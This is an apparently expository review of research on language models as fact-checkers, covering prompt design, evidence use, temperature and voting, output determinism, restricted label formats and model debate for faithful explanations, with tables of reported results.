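Nobody in these two experiments read an explanation that cited evidence, so the results can't show whether readers would have done better with one. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did test explanations that cited evidence, in an experiment with 291 American adults. Participants saw six news headlines in mock social media posts, with fact-checks that supposedly came from either an AI system or human checkers. Some fact-checks cited information that contradicted the post, some pointed to suspicious wording, and some gave no reason. Participants understood the fact-checks that cited evidence better than those that pointed to wording.

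Readers trusted AI and human checkers about equally because two common beliefs about machines had opposite effects. People who thought of machines as objective and precise trusted the AI more, and people who thought that machines lack human judgment trusted it less. People were more likely to doubt the AI's judgment when the check relied on evidence. According to *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, a summary from Penn State, the lead researchers' university, participants thought AI was good at spotting telltale features of language and people were better at comparing sources.

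GPT-4o seems to be better at weighing evidence than at judging wording, the opposite of what people assume. When it judged claims by their wording and speaker details, it got 67 percent of its overall verdicts right with only true and false to choose from. In the test by DeVerna and colleagues, a version that could search the web got 77 percent right with six grades to choose from, though it often found PolitiFact's own answer. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in Penn State's summary, saying that AI can be much better than humans at sifting evidence efficiently, "despite what people think". A platform that explains its verdicts by pointing to a claim's wording would be asking readers to trust a skill that people overestimate in AI.

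Wording carries information, but often about something other than truth. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Potthast and colleagues, in which writing style separated extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.46 at separating fake news from real news. Readers who learn from content explanations to distrust heated language may therefore get better at recognising partisan articles, even though some of those articles are true.

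Some participants noticed that evidence was missing. One reader in the second experiment by Gong and colleagues wrote that a claim's accuracy could not be settled "without access to supporting evidence". Another reconsidered a claim because she thought someone in the speaker's position was less likely to say things she hadn't verified. People do use evidence when it is available. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let readers open the documents behind an AI fact-check. Those who also had a conventional explanation of the verdict reported using the documents for 71 percent of their decisions and the explanation for 61 percent.

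There is still a case for explaining a verdict by wording and speaker when a claim is too new for anyone to have gathered evidence. The gains from single explanations in the first experiment support using such explanations if they support the correct verdict often enough. GPT-4o's separate content and social verdicts did not meet that condition, as they were right only about 47 percent of the time on average. Even a correct explanation may give readers little basis for judging the claim. For example, the social explanation of Cuomo's quarantine claim omitted the state order that made the claim true.

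## GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3 on misused studies: how the prompt changes the verdict

False health claims often cite a genuine study that doesn't show what they say it shows, so giving a model the study doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) gave three models 84 such claims along with the studies they cite, to test how often the models would notice the mismatch and whether they would explain it the way an expert had. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

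The claims come originally from *Missci* (2024), a dataset whose annotators followed the links in published fact-checks and kept a scientific publication only if the false claim explicitly relied on it. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, then had two biology students link the fact-checkers' points to passages in the studies. One of the claims is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. It relies on a 2005 paper, which found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection by an earlier coronavirus in cell cultures. The paper is sound, but the claim also assumes that the two drugs work alike, that the two viruses behave alike, and that results in cell cultures hold in patients.

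### A one-line question and a checklist

Ghafoor and colleagues used two prompts. They adapted the short one from Glockner and colleagues, in whose version the model receives the study and rates the claim based on it as "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Enough Information". The detailed prompt is a checklist. The model has to summarise the study, work out what the claim asserts, and find the parts of the study that support the claim, contradict it or "have been distorted or exaggerated" by it. The prompt also defines the labels, and "Incorrect" covers any claim that misrepresents the study. The model writes three to ten sentences of reasoning and then its verdict, as in the reasoning-first set-up.

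Each model received either the full study or only the relevant passages, and ran three times on every combination. Every claim is false, so "Incorrect" is always the right answer. The table shows results for the short prompt before each arrow and for the detailed prompt after it. All figures are percentages and exclude a few missing answers. All except consistency are averages over the three runs.

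| Model and evidence | "Incorrect" (right) | "Correct" (wrong) | Undecided | Verdict consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full study | 32.54 → 74.60 | 20.63 → 15.87 | 46.83 → 9.52 | 71.43 → 72.62 |
| GPT-5, passages | 42.46 → 69.05 | 18.65 → 19.05 | 38.10 → 11.90 | 77.38 → 95.24 |
| Qwen3, full study | 39.68 → 73.41 | 30.56 → 23.81 | 29.76 → 2.78 | 80.95 → 85.71 |
| Qwen3, passages | 31.75 → 76.98 | 27.78 → 19.84 | 40.48 → 3.17 | 79.76 → 86.90 |
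| Claude, full study | 19.84 → 44.58 | 32.14 → 38.55 | 45.63 → 15.66 | 87.80 → 100 |
| Claude, passages | 34.52 → 48.02 | 48.81 → 26.59 | 16.67 → 21.83 | 95.24 → 97.62 |

When GPT-5 was given the full study, the detailed prompt raised its share of correct verdicts by 42 percentage points. About 37 of those points came from claims it had left undecided, and fewer than 5 came from false claims it had accepted. When it was given the selected passages, it accepted false claims equally often under both prompts. The detailed prompt mostly changed GPT-5's verdicts on claims it already didn't accept.

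The undecided verdicts may not have been mistakes. If someone asks whether a 2005 experiment on cells shows that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, "Not Enough Information" is a sensible answer, since the experiment neither shows it nor rules it out. The detailed prompt instead asks whether the claim represents the study fairly, and it plainly doesn't. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by language models, uses a prompt that allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. The prompt warns that a model without this rule will call too many claims false. Under that rule, the hydroxychloroquine claim would probably be undecided.

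Glockner and colleagues used a more lenient standard when they tested older fact-checking models on these claims, counting any verdict other than "supported" as a successful rejection. By that standard, GPT-5 with the full study improves only from 79 to 84 percent under the detailed prompt, and Claude falls from 68 to 61 percent.

The detailed prompt differs from the short one in several ways, and Ghafoor and colleagues did not test them separately. The definition of "Incorrect" seems the most likely cause of GPT-5's gain, because undecided verdicts fell so much while acceptances hardly changed, but this explanation is tentative. The definition also affects what a reader learns. For example, the claim that exercise lowers blood pressure is true, but it would misrepresent its source if it cited a study of rats that never measured blood pressure. Labelling that claim only "Incorrect" would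 mislead people about exercise.

Fewer undecided verdicts are an improvement only if the evidence settles the claims, and models are bad at recognising when it doesn't. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC competition, which tests fact-checking on real claims, scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The 84 health claims can't reveal this weakness, because the scoring never counts an undecided verdict as correct.

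The effect of giving the models more to read is much less clear. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) found that six models scored lower on Japanese claims when they had to locate the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. Here, GPT-5 did better with the passages under the short prompt and with the full study under the detailed one, while Qwen3 did the opposite. These differences are about 4 to 10 points. With only 84 claims, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 or 11 points, and Ghafoor and colleagues warn that small differences are only indicative. The gains GPT-5 and Qwen3 made from the detailed prompt are far too large to dismiss this way.

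### The same wrong answer three times

GPT-5's right verdicts more than doubled with the full study, but its consistency barely changed, rising from 71.43 to 72.62 percent. Its three runs still gave differing verdicts on roughly 23 of the 84 claims. With the selected passages and the detailed prompt, its consistency was much higher, at 95.24 percent, though it was right slightly less often.

Claude is the extreme case, because with the full study and the detailed prompt it never changed its verdict between runs, yet it was right on 44.58 percent of the claims. The percentages fit 83 claims, not 84, so one claim seems to be missing. Claude called 37 claims incorrect and 32 correct, was undecided on 13, and gave no usable answer on one. Rerunning it on any of the 32 claims it called correct would have produced the same false endorsement each time, so voting over repeated runs would not have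 corrected the error.

Consistency was no sign of accuracy, as with GPT-4o's 98.25 percent agreement on political and COVID-19 claims. A model that takes a result in cells as proof of a result in patients may make that mistake in every run. Disagreement between runs is more informative, because at least one of the verdicts must be wrong.

The comparison between models is also less reliable than it looks, because they may not have run at the same temperature. Ghafoor and colleagues report 0.1 for all three, but Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 rejects any temperature other than the default, and the error message quoted in *GPT-5 models* indicates the same for GPT-5. The researchers, or software between them and the models, may have dropped the setting for these two. Only Qwen3, which the researchers ran themselves, would then have had a temperature of 0.1. Claude's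 perfect consistency would be surprising in that case, since chance would have played a larger part in its wording.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, got 76.19 percent right in a single run with the full study and the detailed prompt, so Claude models in general aren't necessarily poor at this task. According to the guide, Opus 4.7 does no internal reasoning before it answers unless a developer turns this on. Ghafoor and colleagues don't say whether they turned it on, and doing so could have changed the model's results.

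### Better verdicts without the study

The models also judged the claims from memory, without being given a study. GPT-5 called 84.92 percent of them incorrect, Qwen3 82.14 percent and Claude 76.59 percent. All three did better this way than with any combination of prompt and evidence.

Part of the reason is surely that the claims were familiar. Fact-checkers had published reviews of them online, and Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that these may have been in the models' training data. The task was also different. A model answering from its training data can draw on everything there about hydroxychloroquine, including later trials in patients, while a model that has to judge by one study from 2005 can't.

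But the studies probably also misled the models. Glockner and colleagues saw this in earlier models, which they tested on the same 84 false claims and on 100 true health claims from other datasets. GPT-4 accepted 3.6 percent of the false claims from memory and 27.4 percent when given passages from the misused studies. Its acceptance of true claims rose only from 49.7 to 55.0 percent when it was given supporting evidence. With evidence, GPT-3.5 accepted more claims of both kinds, going from 1.6 to 38.9 percent on the false ones and from 47.3 to 78.0 percent on the true ones. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that deceptive evidence can also shift GPT-5's assessment of false claims.

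The good results from memory make the explanations harder to interpret. GPT-5 may draw on years of news coverage to conclude that hydroxychloroquine doesn't cure COVID-19, and then search the study for a flaw that fits. Its explanation could describe the evidence accurately but misrepresent how GPT-5 reached the verdict, and so be a poor guide to how it would handle a claim that nobody had reviewed yet.

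Ghafoor and colleagues tried to check whether the models relied on memory by testing them on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5 and Claude each called 70 percent of the claims incorrect, and Qwen3 called 80 percent incorrect. The models evidently didn't depend on memory for every verdict, but with ten claims, a single verdict changes a model's result by ten percentage points.

### What true claims would reveal

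A program that always printed "Incorrect" would score 100 percent on the 84 claims. Llama 2, one of the older models that Glockner and colleagues tested, came close to doing this. When it judged the claims from memory, it called all of the false ones false, but also 69.3 percent of the true ones.

The detailed prompt could push a model in the same direction, because it tells the model to look for distortions. Glockner and colleagues tried a prompt that listed common reasoning errors and told the model to identify any that applied, or to answer "No Fallacy" if the claim followed from the evidence. GPT-3.5 reported errors in 85.3 percent of the false claims and 92.3 percent of the true ones. That prompt was more leading than the checklist, and the model is old. Still, Ghafoor and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain from their checklist came from closer reading and how much from greater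 suspicion. They write that they would need to test claims that the evidence supports to find out.

A newer model shows the same imbalance on political claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading posts were, and tested the scores on claims that PolitiFact had rated. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, the model recognised 92.3 percent of the 1,958 false or mostly false claims, but only 52.2 percent of the 201 true or mostly true ones. It was right on about 89 percent of all the claims, slightly less than the 91 percent it would have got by calling everything false. The exact figures are uncertain, because a lower cut-off should catch more false claims and clear fewer true ones, but the paper reports the reverse. Scoring political claims is also a different task from comparing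 a health claim with a study. But if GPT-5 with the checklist were similarly unbalanced, a platform using it would label many accurate health claims "Incorrect".

### Comparing the model's reasons with the expert's

Ghafoor and colleagues also examined the explanations that the models wrote when given the full study and the detailed prompt. For each claim that a model called incorrect in at least one run, they took one explanation that gave that verdict. The expert explanations came from reviews of health claims on the site Health Feedback, and one of the researchers copied the part of each review that explains how the claim departs from the study.

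GPT-5 then broke both texts into parts by copying phrases word for word. It looked first for the study's context, such as its design and population, then for its findings, and then for sentences that explain why the claim doesn't follow. It labelled each of those sentences with one of nine reasoning errors, such as "hasty generalisation" (drawing a broad conclusion from too little evidence) or "fallacy of exclusion" (leaving out relevant evidence).

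The researchers call the result a reasoning graph. It is a set of short paths, each running from the claim through the context and findings to one kind of error. For a claim about a drug, a path might note that the study used cell cultures, that the drug reduced infection in them, and that cells in a dish are not patients, and then end at hasty generalisation.

A model's path matches the expert's if both have the same error label and their texts are similar enough. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 rated the similarity of each pair of parts from 0 to 5. The researchers took the majority score, or the median if all three differed, and required at least a 3 for a match.

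This test is strict about labels. If one person called the step from cells to patients a hasty generalisation and another called it a fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole, their paths wouldn't match even though they had spotted the same flaw. The models agreed only moderately on labels, with scores of 0.43 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test is lenient about wording, however. The instructions allow a score of 3 for texts that address the same point but take different stances on it, so two sentences that contradict each other could count as similar.

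A path that doesn't match may still give a good reason, because the expert may not have listed every flaw. The researchers therefore tested the unmatched paths in two more ways.

The researchers first tested whether the study supports each part of the path, which they call grounding. GPT-5 wrote five questions about each part and answered them twice, once from the part itself and once from the full study. One researcher compared the answers and then rechecked every part that had failed. In the second test, the three models rated from 0 to 2 whether the path was relevant to the claim and whether it was sufficient to justify the verdict. The researchers accepted every path that matched the expert's, and accepted others only if they got a 2 on both ratings.

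| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims where the reasoning matched the expert's (share of 84 claims) | 32.1% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| Paths found in the explanations | 158 | 84 | 127 |
| Paths that matched the expert's (share of that model's paths) | 19.0% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Paths accepted in the end (share of that model's paths) | 81.7% | 86.9% | 80.3% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 gave the right verdict about equally often, but GPT-5's reasons matched the expert's on twice as many claims. GPT-5 also gave more reasons, so it had more chances to match.

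Claude's share of matching claims is low largely because it accepted 32 false claims, which then could not produce a match. Of the 37 claims it called incorrect, it matched the expert on 7, or 19 percent. The equivalent figure is at most 21 percent for Qwen3 and at most 43 percent for GPT-5. Claude's 86.9 percent share of accepted paths covers only the explanations that came with a right verdict, and leaves out what it wrote in defence of the 32 false claims, so it doesn't show that Claude is the best at explaining.

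Most of the accepted paths gave reasons that the expert had not given, or had given under another label. In one case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert identified only a hasty generalisation. The model identified it too, but also pointed to evidence that the claim had left out, and this second reason passed all the tests. This supports the decision not to treat every departure from the expert as a mistake.

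The acceptance rates depend partly on a recheck of the failed parts by one researcher, who worked alone and could see which model had written each explanation. The recheck raised the share of Qwen3's paths that were unmatched but grounded from 49.6 to 81.1 percent. Without it, Qwen3's acceptance rate could not have exceeded 60 percent. Ghafoor and colleagues attribute the initial failures to questions that were too general or didn't fit the level of detail in the study. They may be right, but a second checker who couldn't see which model had written what would have made the correction more convincing.

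The judges in the last test were the three models under examination, so each helped score its own reasoning. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) added a judge from another model family to reduce models' bias towards related models, but this test had no outside judge. The prompt also told the judges that the verdict was "Incorrect" and to assume that the parts of the path were valid. Under these conditions, they gave almost no path a 0. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) warns that model judges can be persuaded by reasoning instead of checking it, and questions whether a model can assess reasoning reliably if it can't tell whether the answer is right. Claude had failed to give the right verdict on more than half of these claims before it judged the arguments against them.

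The acceptance rates, even if accurate, apply to single paths, but a reader sees the whole explanation. GPT-5's explanations contained about two paths each, so if the rejected paths were spread evenly among them, roughly a third would include at least one reason that the study didn't support or that didn't justify the verdict.

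## Temperature, repeated runs and the option to answer "unclear"

A developer whose system gives unstable or undecided verdicts can try some quick remedies before looking for better evidence. Lowering the temperature makes the output less random, voting over several runs reduces the effect of the remaining randomness, and the list of permitted labels determines whether the model can withhold judgment. Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) tried all three in *Global-Liar*, using five versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023.

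The researchers collected 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions of the world, half of them true and half false. The false ones came from fact-checks by the news agency AFP, and the true ones from leading newspapers. Half of the statements dated from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended, and most of the results concern those 300. The researchers prompted the models to answer with one word, "true", "false" or "unclear", without explanation. They ran each version five times on each statement and kept its most frequent answer.

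### What five runs added

Mirza and colleagues measured stability as the share of the five runs that gave the most frequent answer, averaged over all statements. This measure is less strict than verdict consistency, because a statement with four matching answers out of five still scores 80 percent. At temperature zero, all five versions were very stable. As the temperature rose, the June versions of GPT-3.5 became much less stable, while both versions of GPT-4 hardly changed.

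At temperature zero, taking the most frequent of five answers instead of the first changed accuracy by at most about half a point for every version, because the five answers were nearly identical. Voting helped only at temperatures above 1, and mostly near 2, where single answers became much worse.

The remaining errors were systematic. GPT-4's March version labeled 27 false statements true but no true statements false, and all five versions labeled the same nine false statements true. The March version was also right on 96 percent of the North American statements but only 64 percent of the African ones. Running the prompt more often would not have added to the model's knowledge of Africa.

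### When the models answered "unclear"

Mirza and colleagues counted undecided verdicts as wrong, and by that measure GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82 percent in March 2023 to 75 percent in June. The score fell because the June version was undecided on 42 true statements, up from 9. It gave slightly fewer wrong true-or-false verdicts than the March version, and when it chose between true and false, it was right 91 percent of the time, about the same as before.

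The researchers then repeated the experiment with only "true" and "false" allowed. They report much lower scores for the forced answers and conclude that forcing a decision brings no gain. However, they compared each version's forced answers on the statements it had previously left undecided with its free answers on all the others, and the undecided statements were presumably harder. The last column below shows approximate results derived from their published scores and counts.

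| Version | Right, counting undecided as wrong | Undecided (of 300) | Right when it chose freely | Right when forced, on the undecided statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March | 67% | 66 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 67% | 60 | 83% | 68% |
| GPT-4, March | 82% | 28 | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-4, June | 75% | 54 | 91% | 65% |

Forcing a model to decide is useful if an undecided verdict counts as an error. With a forced decision, GPT-4's March version would have gone from 82 to about 90 percent correct, assuming its other answers stayed the same. Forcing a decision is less useful if a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict. The June version would have added about 35 right verdicts and 19 wrong ones, and all 54 would have looked as confident as the rest.

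The undecided verdicts therefore contained some information about reliability, at least for the June versions, but they were a poor guide to whether a statement was true. GPT-3.5's March version left 66 statements undecided, and 57 of them were false. GPT-4's June version left 54 undecided, and 42 of them were true, so a platform can't safely treat "unclear" as "false".

The models were less accurate, less stable and more often undecided on statements from after September 2021. One would hope to see more disagreement between runs and more undecided verdicts when a model has less information, which is a reason to record both before trying to remove them.

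### Why a vote can make things worse

The Eastmere example, in which the model has misread the council reports, shows what voting does to an error. At temperature 1, the model answers "True" 63 percent of the time, "False" (the correct verdict) 23 percent and "Unknown" 14 percent. The chance that three independent runs all agree is

0.63³ + 0.23³ + 0.14³ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 percent. Almost all of this is agreement on the wrong verdict. At temperature 0.5, where the probabilities are 84, 11 and 4 percent, three runs agree about 60 percent of the time. The chance that all three are right falls from about 1.2 percent to 0.15 percent.

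If the developer takes a vote of five runs at temperature 1, "True" gets at least three votes about 73 percent of the time. "False", the correct verdict, does so only about 8 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for a single run. With a hundred runs, "True" would win almost every time. If the model had read the reports properly and given "False" the 63 percent, the same vote would have raised the chance of a correct verdict from 63 to 73 percent. Voting, much like lowering the temperature, favours whichever verdict is already most likely.

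A test on AI-written news fits this reasoning. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, write roughly 90 news stories with errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They extracted 1,337 separate claims by hand and asked GPT-4o and GLM-4 whether each was accurate. Each model judged the claims once at temperature 0, then five times at temperature 1 with a majority vote. The table gives percentages of claims, with the single run before each arrow and the majority vote after it.

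| Judge and writer of the stories | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on GPT-4o's stories | 50.1 → 49.5 | 4.7 → 6.0 | 45.2 → 44.5 |
| GPT-4o on GLM's stories | 63.4 → 62.2 | 1.4 → 1.9 | 35.2 → 35.9 |
| GLM-4 on GPT-4o's stories | 40.9 → 41.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 57.4 → 56.2 |
| GLM-4 on GLM's stories | 53.0 → 52.3 | 2.3 → 4.5 | 44.7 → 43.1 |

The vote required five times as many runs and changed very little. Wrong verdicts rose slightly in every row, from 69 to 97 in total. Yao and colleagues changed the temperature and the number of runs together, so their results can't show which change caused the rise.

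Search results made a much bigger difference. When GPT-4o received them for the claims in its own stories, the share without a verdict fell from 45 to 16 percent, and the share with a correct verdict rose from 50 to 71 percent. Wrong verdicts also rose, from 5 to 13 percent, often because the results were irrelevant. The search found nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o gave verdicts on 74 of them, 64 of which were correct. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty list of results prompted it to guess that the claims were false. About three quarters of the claims in GPT-4o's stories were false, so this guess would usually be right for them, but it would usually be wrong for a set of mostly true claims.

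Voting also determines only the label. Five runs can produce five different explanations, and the system still has to pick one to show. Two runs that both answer "False" may give different reasons, and one of those reasons may be wrong. In tests by Yao and colleagues, voting did not consistently change how many correct verdicts came with faulty reasoning.

### Different answers at temperature zero

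On most commercial services, the same prompt can produce different text from one run to the next even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this variation to rounding.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was too small to register. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A language model computes its scores with an enormous number of additions. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and to save time it orders the additions differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same request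 can get slightly different scores at different times.

The engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

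Differences this small can change the model's choice of word only when two options are almost tied. If "True" scores 2.0 and "False" scores 1.0, rounding won't reverse them. When a prompt asks for the verdict first, there are few chances for it to change because it depends on one or two words. When the reasoning comes first, a near-tie at any of hundreds of words can change the argument, and possibly the verdict.

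Even short answers can change between runs, though. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2, running at temperature zero, called 249 genuine entertainment articles fake. On a second run of the same prompt, it changed its verdict on 94 of them, or 37.8 percent. Because all 249 were errors from the first run, they probably included an unusual number of close calls. Nobody reran the 1,172 genuine entertainment articles that the model had judged correctly. If none of those verdicts had changed, the overall rate of change would have been 6.6 percent.

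The study tested whether a new prompt that cast the model as an expert on entertainment news would correct the errors. Rerunning the old prompt removed 94 errors, and the new prompt corrected 77 of the 155 that persisted. If the study had compared the new prompt with the original results, many corrections that would have happened anyway could have been attributed to the prompt. The same risk applies to any before-and-after comparison of prompts based on one run of each.

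### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many published methods begin with "set the temperature to zero", but the makers of several leading models have removed that option. Anthropic still let developers set either the temperature or top_p, which limits the model's choice to the most likely words, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Anthropic's guide for its newest models, the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, tells developers to omit both settings and warns that some values cause an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud service, states that the temperature for that earlier model must be 1.0 or unset.

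OpenAI's recent models accept a temperature only when reasoning is off, and the default reasoning setting varies by model. Reasoning is off by default in GPT-5.2, according to a user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum. According to another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature if the developer leaves reasoning unspecified, but GPT-5.5 doesn't, because its default is different. Code that worked on one model can therefore fail on its successor. The documentation for Kimi, a family of Chinese models, marks the temperature as "Cannot be modified" for one group of models and gives adjustable defaults for others.

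Developers who run an open model on their own computers can choose any temperature and, with changes like those Thinking Machines made, can get identical text every time. With the newest closed models, researchers can no longer repeat the older experiments as described, and a single run is no longer a close guide to the verdict the model gives most often. They have to run the prompt several times and report how often the verdict changed. Developers also can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, so chance can affect the argument as well as the verdict whenever the model reasons first.

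### Formats that allow only listed labels

When Mirza and colleagues allowed only "true" and "false", the models still returned "NA" 39 times. In the main experiment, the researchers' software changed any answer outside the permitted labels to the most similar permitted one.

A stricter method enforces the list while the model is writing. When the model reaches the verdict, the software discards every word that isn't a permitted label and chooses among the rest. Commercial services offer features of this kind, such as Anthropic's "structured outputs", which are guaranteed to fit a template the developer supplies.

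Suppose a model has only the 2019 report on Eastmere's libraries, so the correct verdict is "Unknown". It assigns 63 percent probability to "Unknown", 23 percent to "True" and 14 percent to "False". If the format permits only "True" and "False", their probabilities rise proportionally to 62 and 38 percent. At temperature zero, the system then prints "True" on every run. Its verdicts are perfectly consistent and include no stray labels, but the output doesn't show that "Unknown" was the most probable answer. If the explanation comes after the verdict, it will support the claim that Eastmere has closed half its libraries.

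The prompts in the study of entertainment news allowed only "real" or "fake", along with a credibility score and a one-sentence reason. The study examined 85 cases in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.2 had called a genuine article fake. In 35 of them, the model's reason treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. Being unable to verify a celebrity divorce is a reason to withhold judgment, but it isn't evidence that the couple are still married. The study didn't test a third label, so it can't show how many of these errors one would have prevented.

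A strict format that includes "unclear" among its permitted labels keeps stray text off the page just as well as one without it. The developer can also count how often the model answers "unclear" and send those claims for a search or to a person.

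## Whether explanations stay within the evidence: debate between models and hidden citations

Even when a search finds the council reports that settle the Eastmere claim, a model may write something they don't contain. GPT-4o added outside facts even when its prompt told it to keep to a claim's wording. In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how often explanations go wrong when a model has evidence, and tried to correct them by having several copies of the model debate the draft.

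GPT-3.5-turbo was given the verdicts and wrote explanations for claims from PolitiHop, a dataset of PolitiFact claims whose verdicts depend on combining several passages. Four Mechanical Turk workers who had passed two qualifying tests checked each sentence of 20 explanations for errors. They found at least one error in 16 of the explanations.

The researchers illustrated the types of error with a claim that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy had written a list of jokes about a nation founded by geniuses and run by idiots. PolitiFact found no credible evidence that he had. Web users credited the list to someone named Fritz Edmunds, and Snopes had traced it to a 2013 post on his blog.

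| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Names, numbers or dates | "Fritz Foxworthy" gets credit for the list |
| Events | Foxworthy finds out that Edmunds made the jokes |
| Descriptions | The person on the web forums becomes "mysterious" |
| Reasoning | The steps don't follow from one another |
| Overgeneralisation | Edmunds spread the rumour and blamed Foxworthy |
| Irrelevant evidence | Foxworthy is famous for his "redneck" jokes |

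Each of the first three rows covers two types, because a model can distort something in the evidence or add something new, so there are nine types in all. The last type is different because PolitiFact's article does say that Foxworthy is famous for those jokes. An explanation that mentions them is padded, but the evidence supports it. Kim and colleagues write that 80 percent of the explanations contained hallucinated details, but their totals count all nine types together, so the share with an unsupported statement may be lower.

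### Two critics, a judge and a reviser

The debate method has five steps.

1. The model writes a draft explanation.
2. Two copies of the model, the debaters, each list the errors they find in the draft and suggest corrections.
3. Another copy, the judge, decides whether the two lists agree.
4. If they don't, each debater reads the other's list and revises its own, and the judge compares them again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
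5. A last copy, the refiner, receives both lists and rewrites the draft.

The researchers wanted one debater to work from a list of nine error types and the other to look for problems without it, so that each would catch what the other missed. In the prompts they published, however, both debaters receive the list.

They compared the debate with a plain prompt, with a prompt that asks for reasoning first, and with a single model that criticises and revises its own draft.

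| Method | Explanations without errors (of 20) | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4 | 25 |
| Reasoning first | 1 | 42 |
| Self-criticism | 4 | 32 |
| Debate | 6 | 17 |

The debate removed about a third of the errors, a useful gain if it holds up. But it produced only two more error-free explanations than the plain prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 14 of its 20 explanations still contained an error. Self-criticism made the results worse, which Kim and colleagues attribute to imprecise feedback. Asking for reasoning first produced the most errors, perhaps because the texts were longer and had more to get wrong.

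The paper's own example of a successful debate is not very convincing. The draft stated, correctly, that the claim suggests Foxworthy wrote the list and that there is no credible evidence he did. One debater objected that the claim doesn't suggest he wrote the list but "falsely attributes it to him", which is the same thing. The other found "no credible evidence" too definitive. After reading each other's objections, both debaters listed both complaints, and the judge declared agreement. The refiner then wrote that the claim "falsely suggests" Foxworthy wrote the list and that "as of now" there is no credible evidence he did.

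This is no more faithful than the draft. The part of the explanation that the researchers print doesn't mention Edmunds either, though his blog post is the best reason to doubt that Foxworthy wrote the list. In the example of self-criticism, which the researchers present as a failure, the model made nearly the same change to the first sentence. Debaters that use the same model can share a mistake, just as repeated runs can. Because the prompt supplies the verdict, the debaters can only improve the argument for it, even if it is wrong.

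Newer models don't always repair their text well. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested repair on descriptions of structured data, a simpler task than fact-checking, with a program that checked the names, numbers and evidence behind each statement. One round of repair raised the share of statements that passed from 19.7 to 28.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 52.1 to 54.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's texts then contained fewer passing statements than before, by 0.47 on average, so its share rose only because it wrote less. (The program is strict about format, so a statement that fails isn't necessarily false.)

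### High scores for unfaithful explanations

Checking explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often use another model to score them. In G-Eval, a common method, a model receives the evidence, the explanation and a description of what to look for, then gives a rating from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the rater and tried four versions, scoring either whole explanations or single sentences, with or without the list of error types.

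Every method of writing explanations averaged between 4.70 and 4.99. The reasoning-first prompt got 4.96 in one version, although people had found errors in 19 of its 20 explanations. The researchers also measured how well the ratings agreed with people's judgments, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. Agreement ranged from 0.008 for whole explanations without the list to 0.150 for single sentences with it. Adding the list and rating sentence by sentence helped, but even the best version barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

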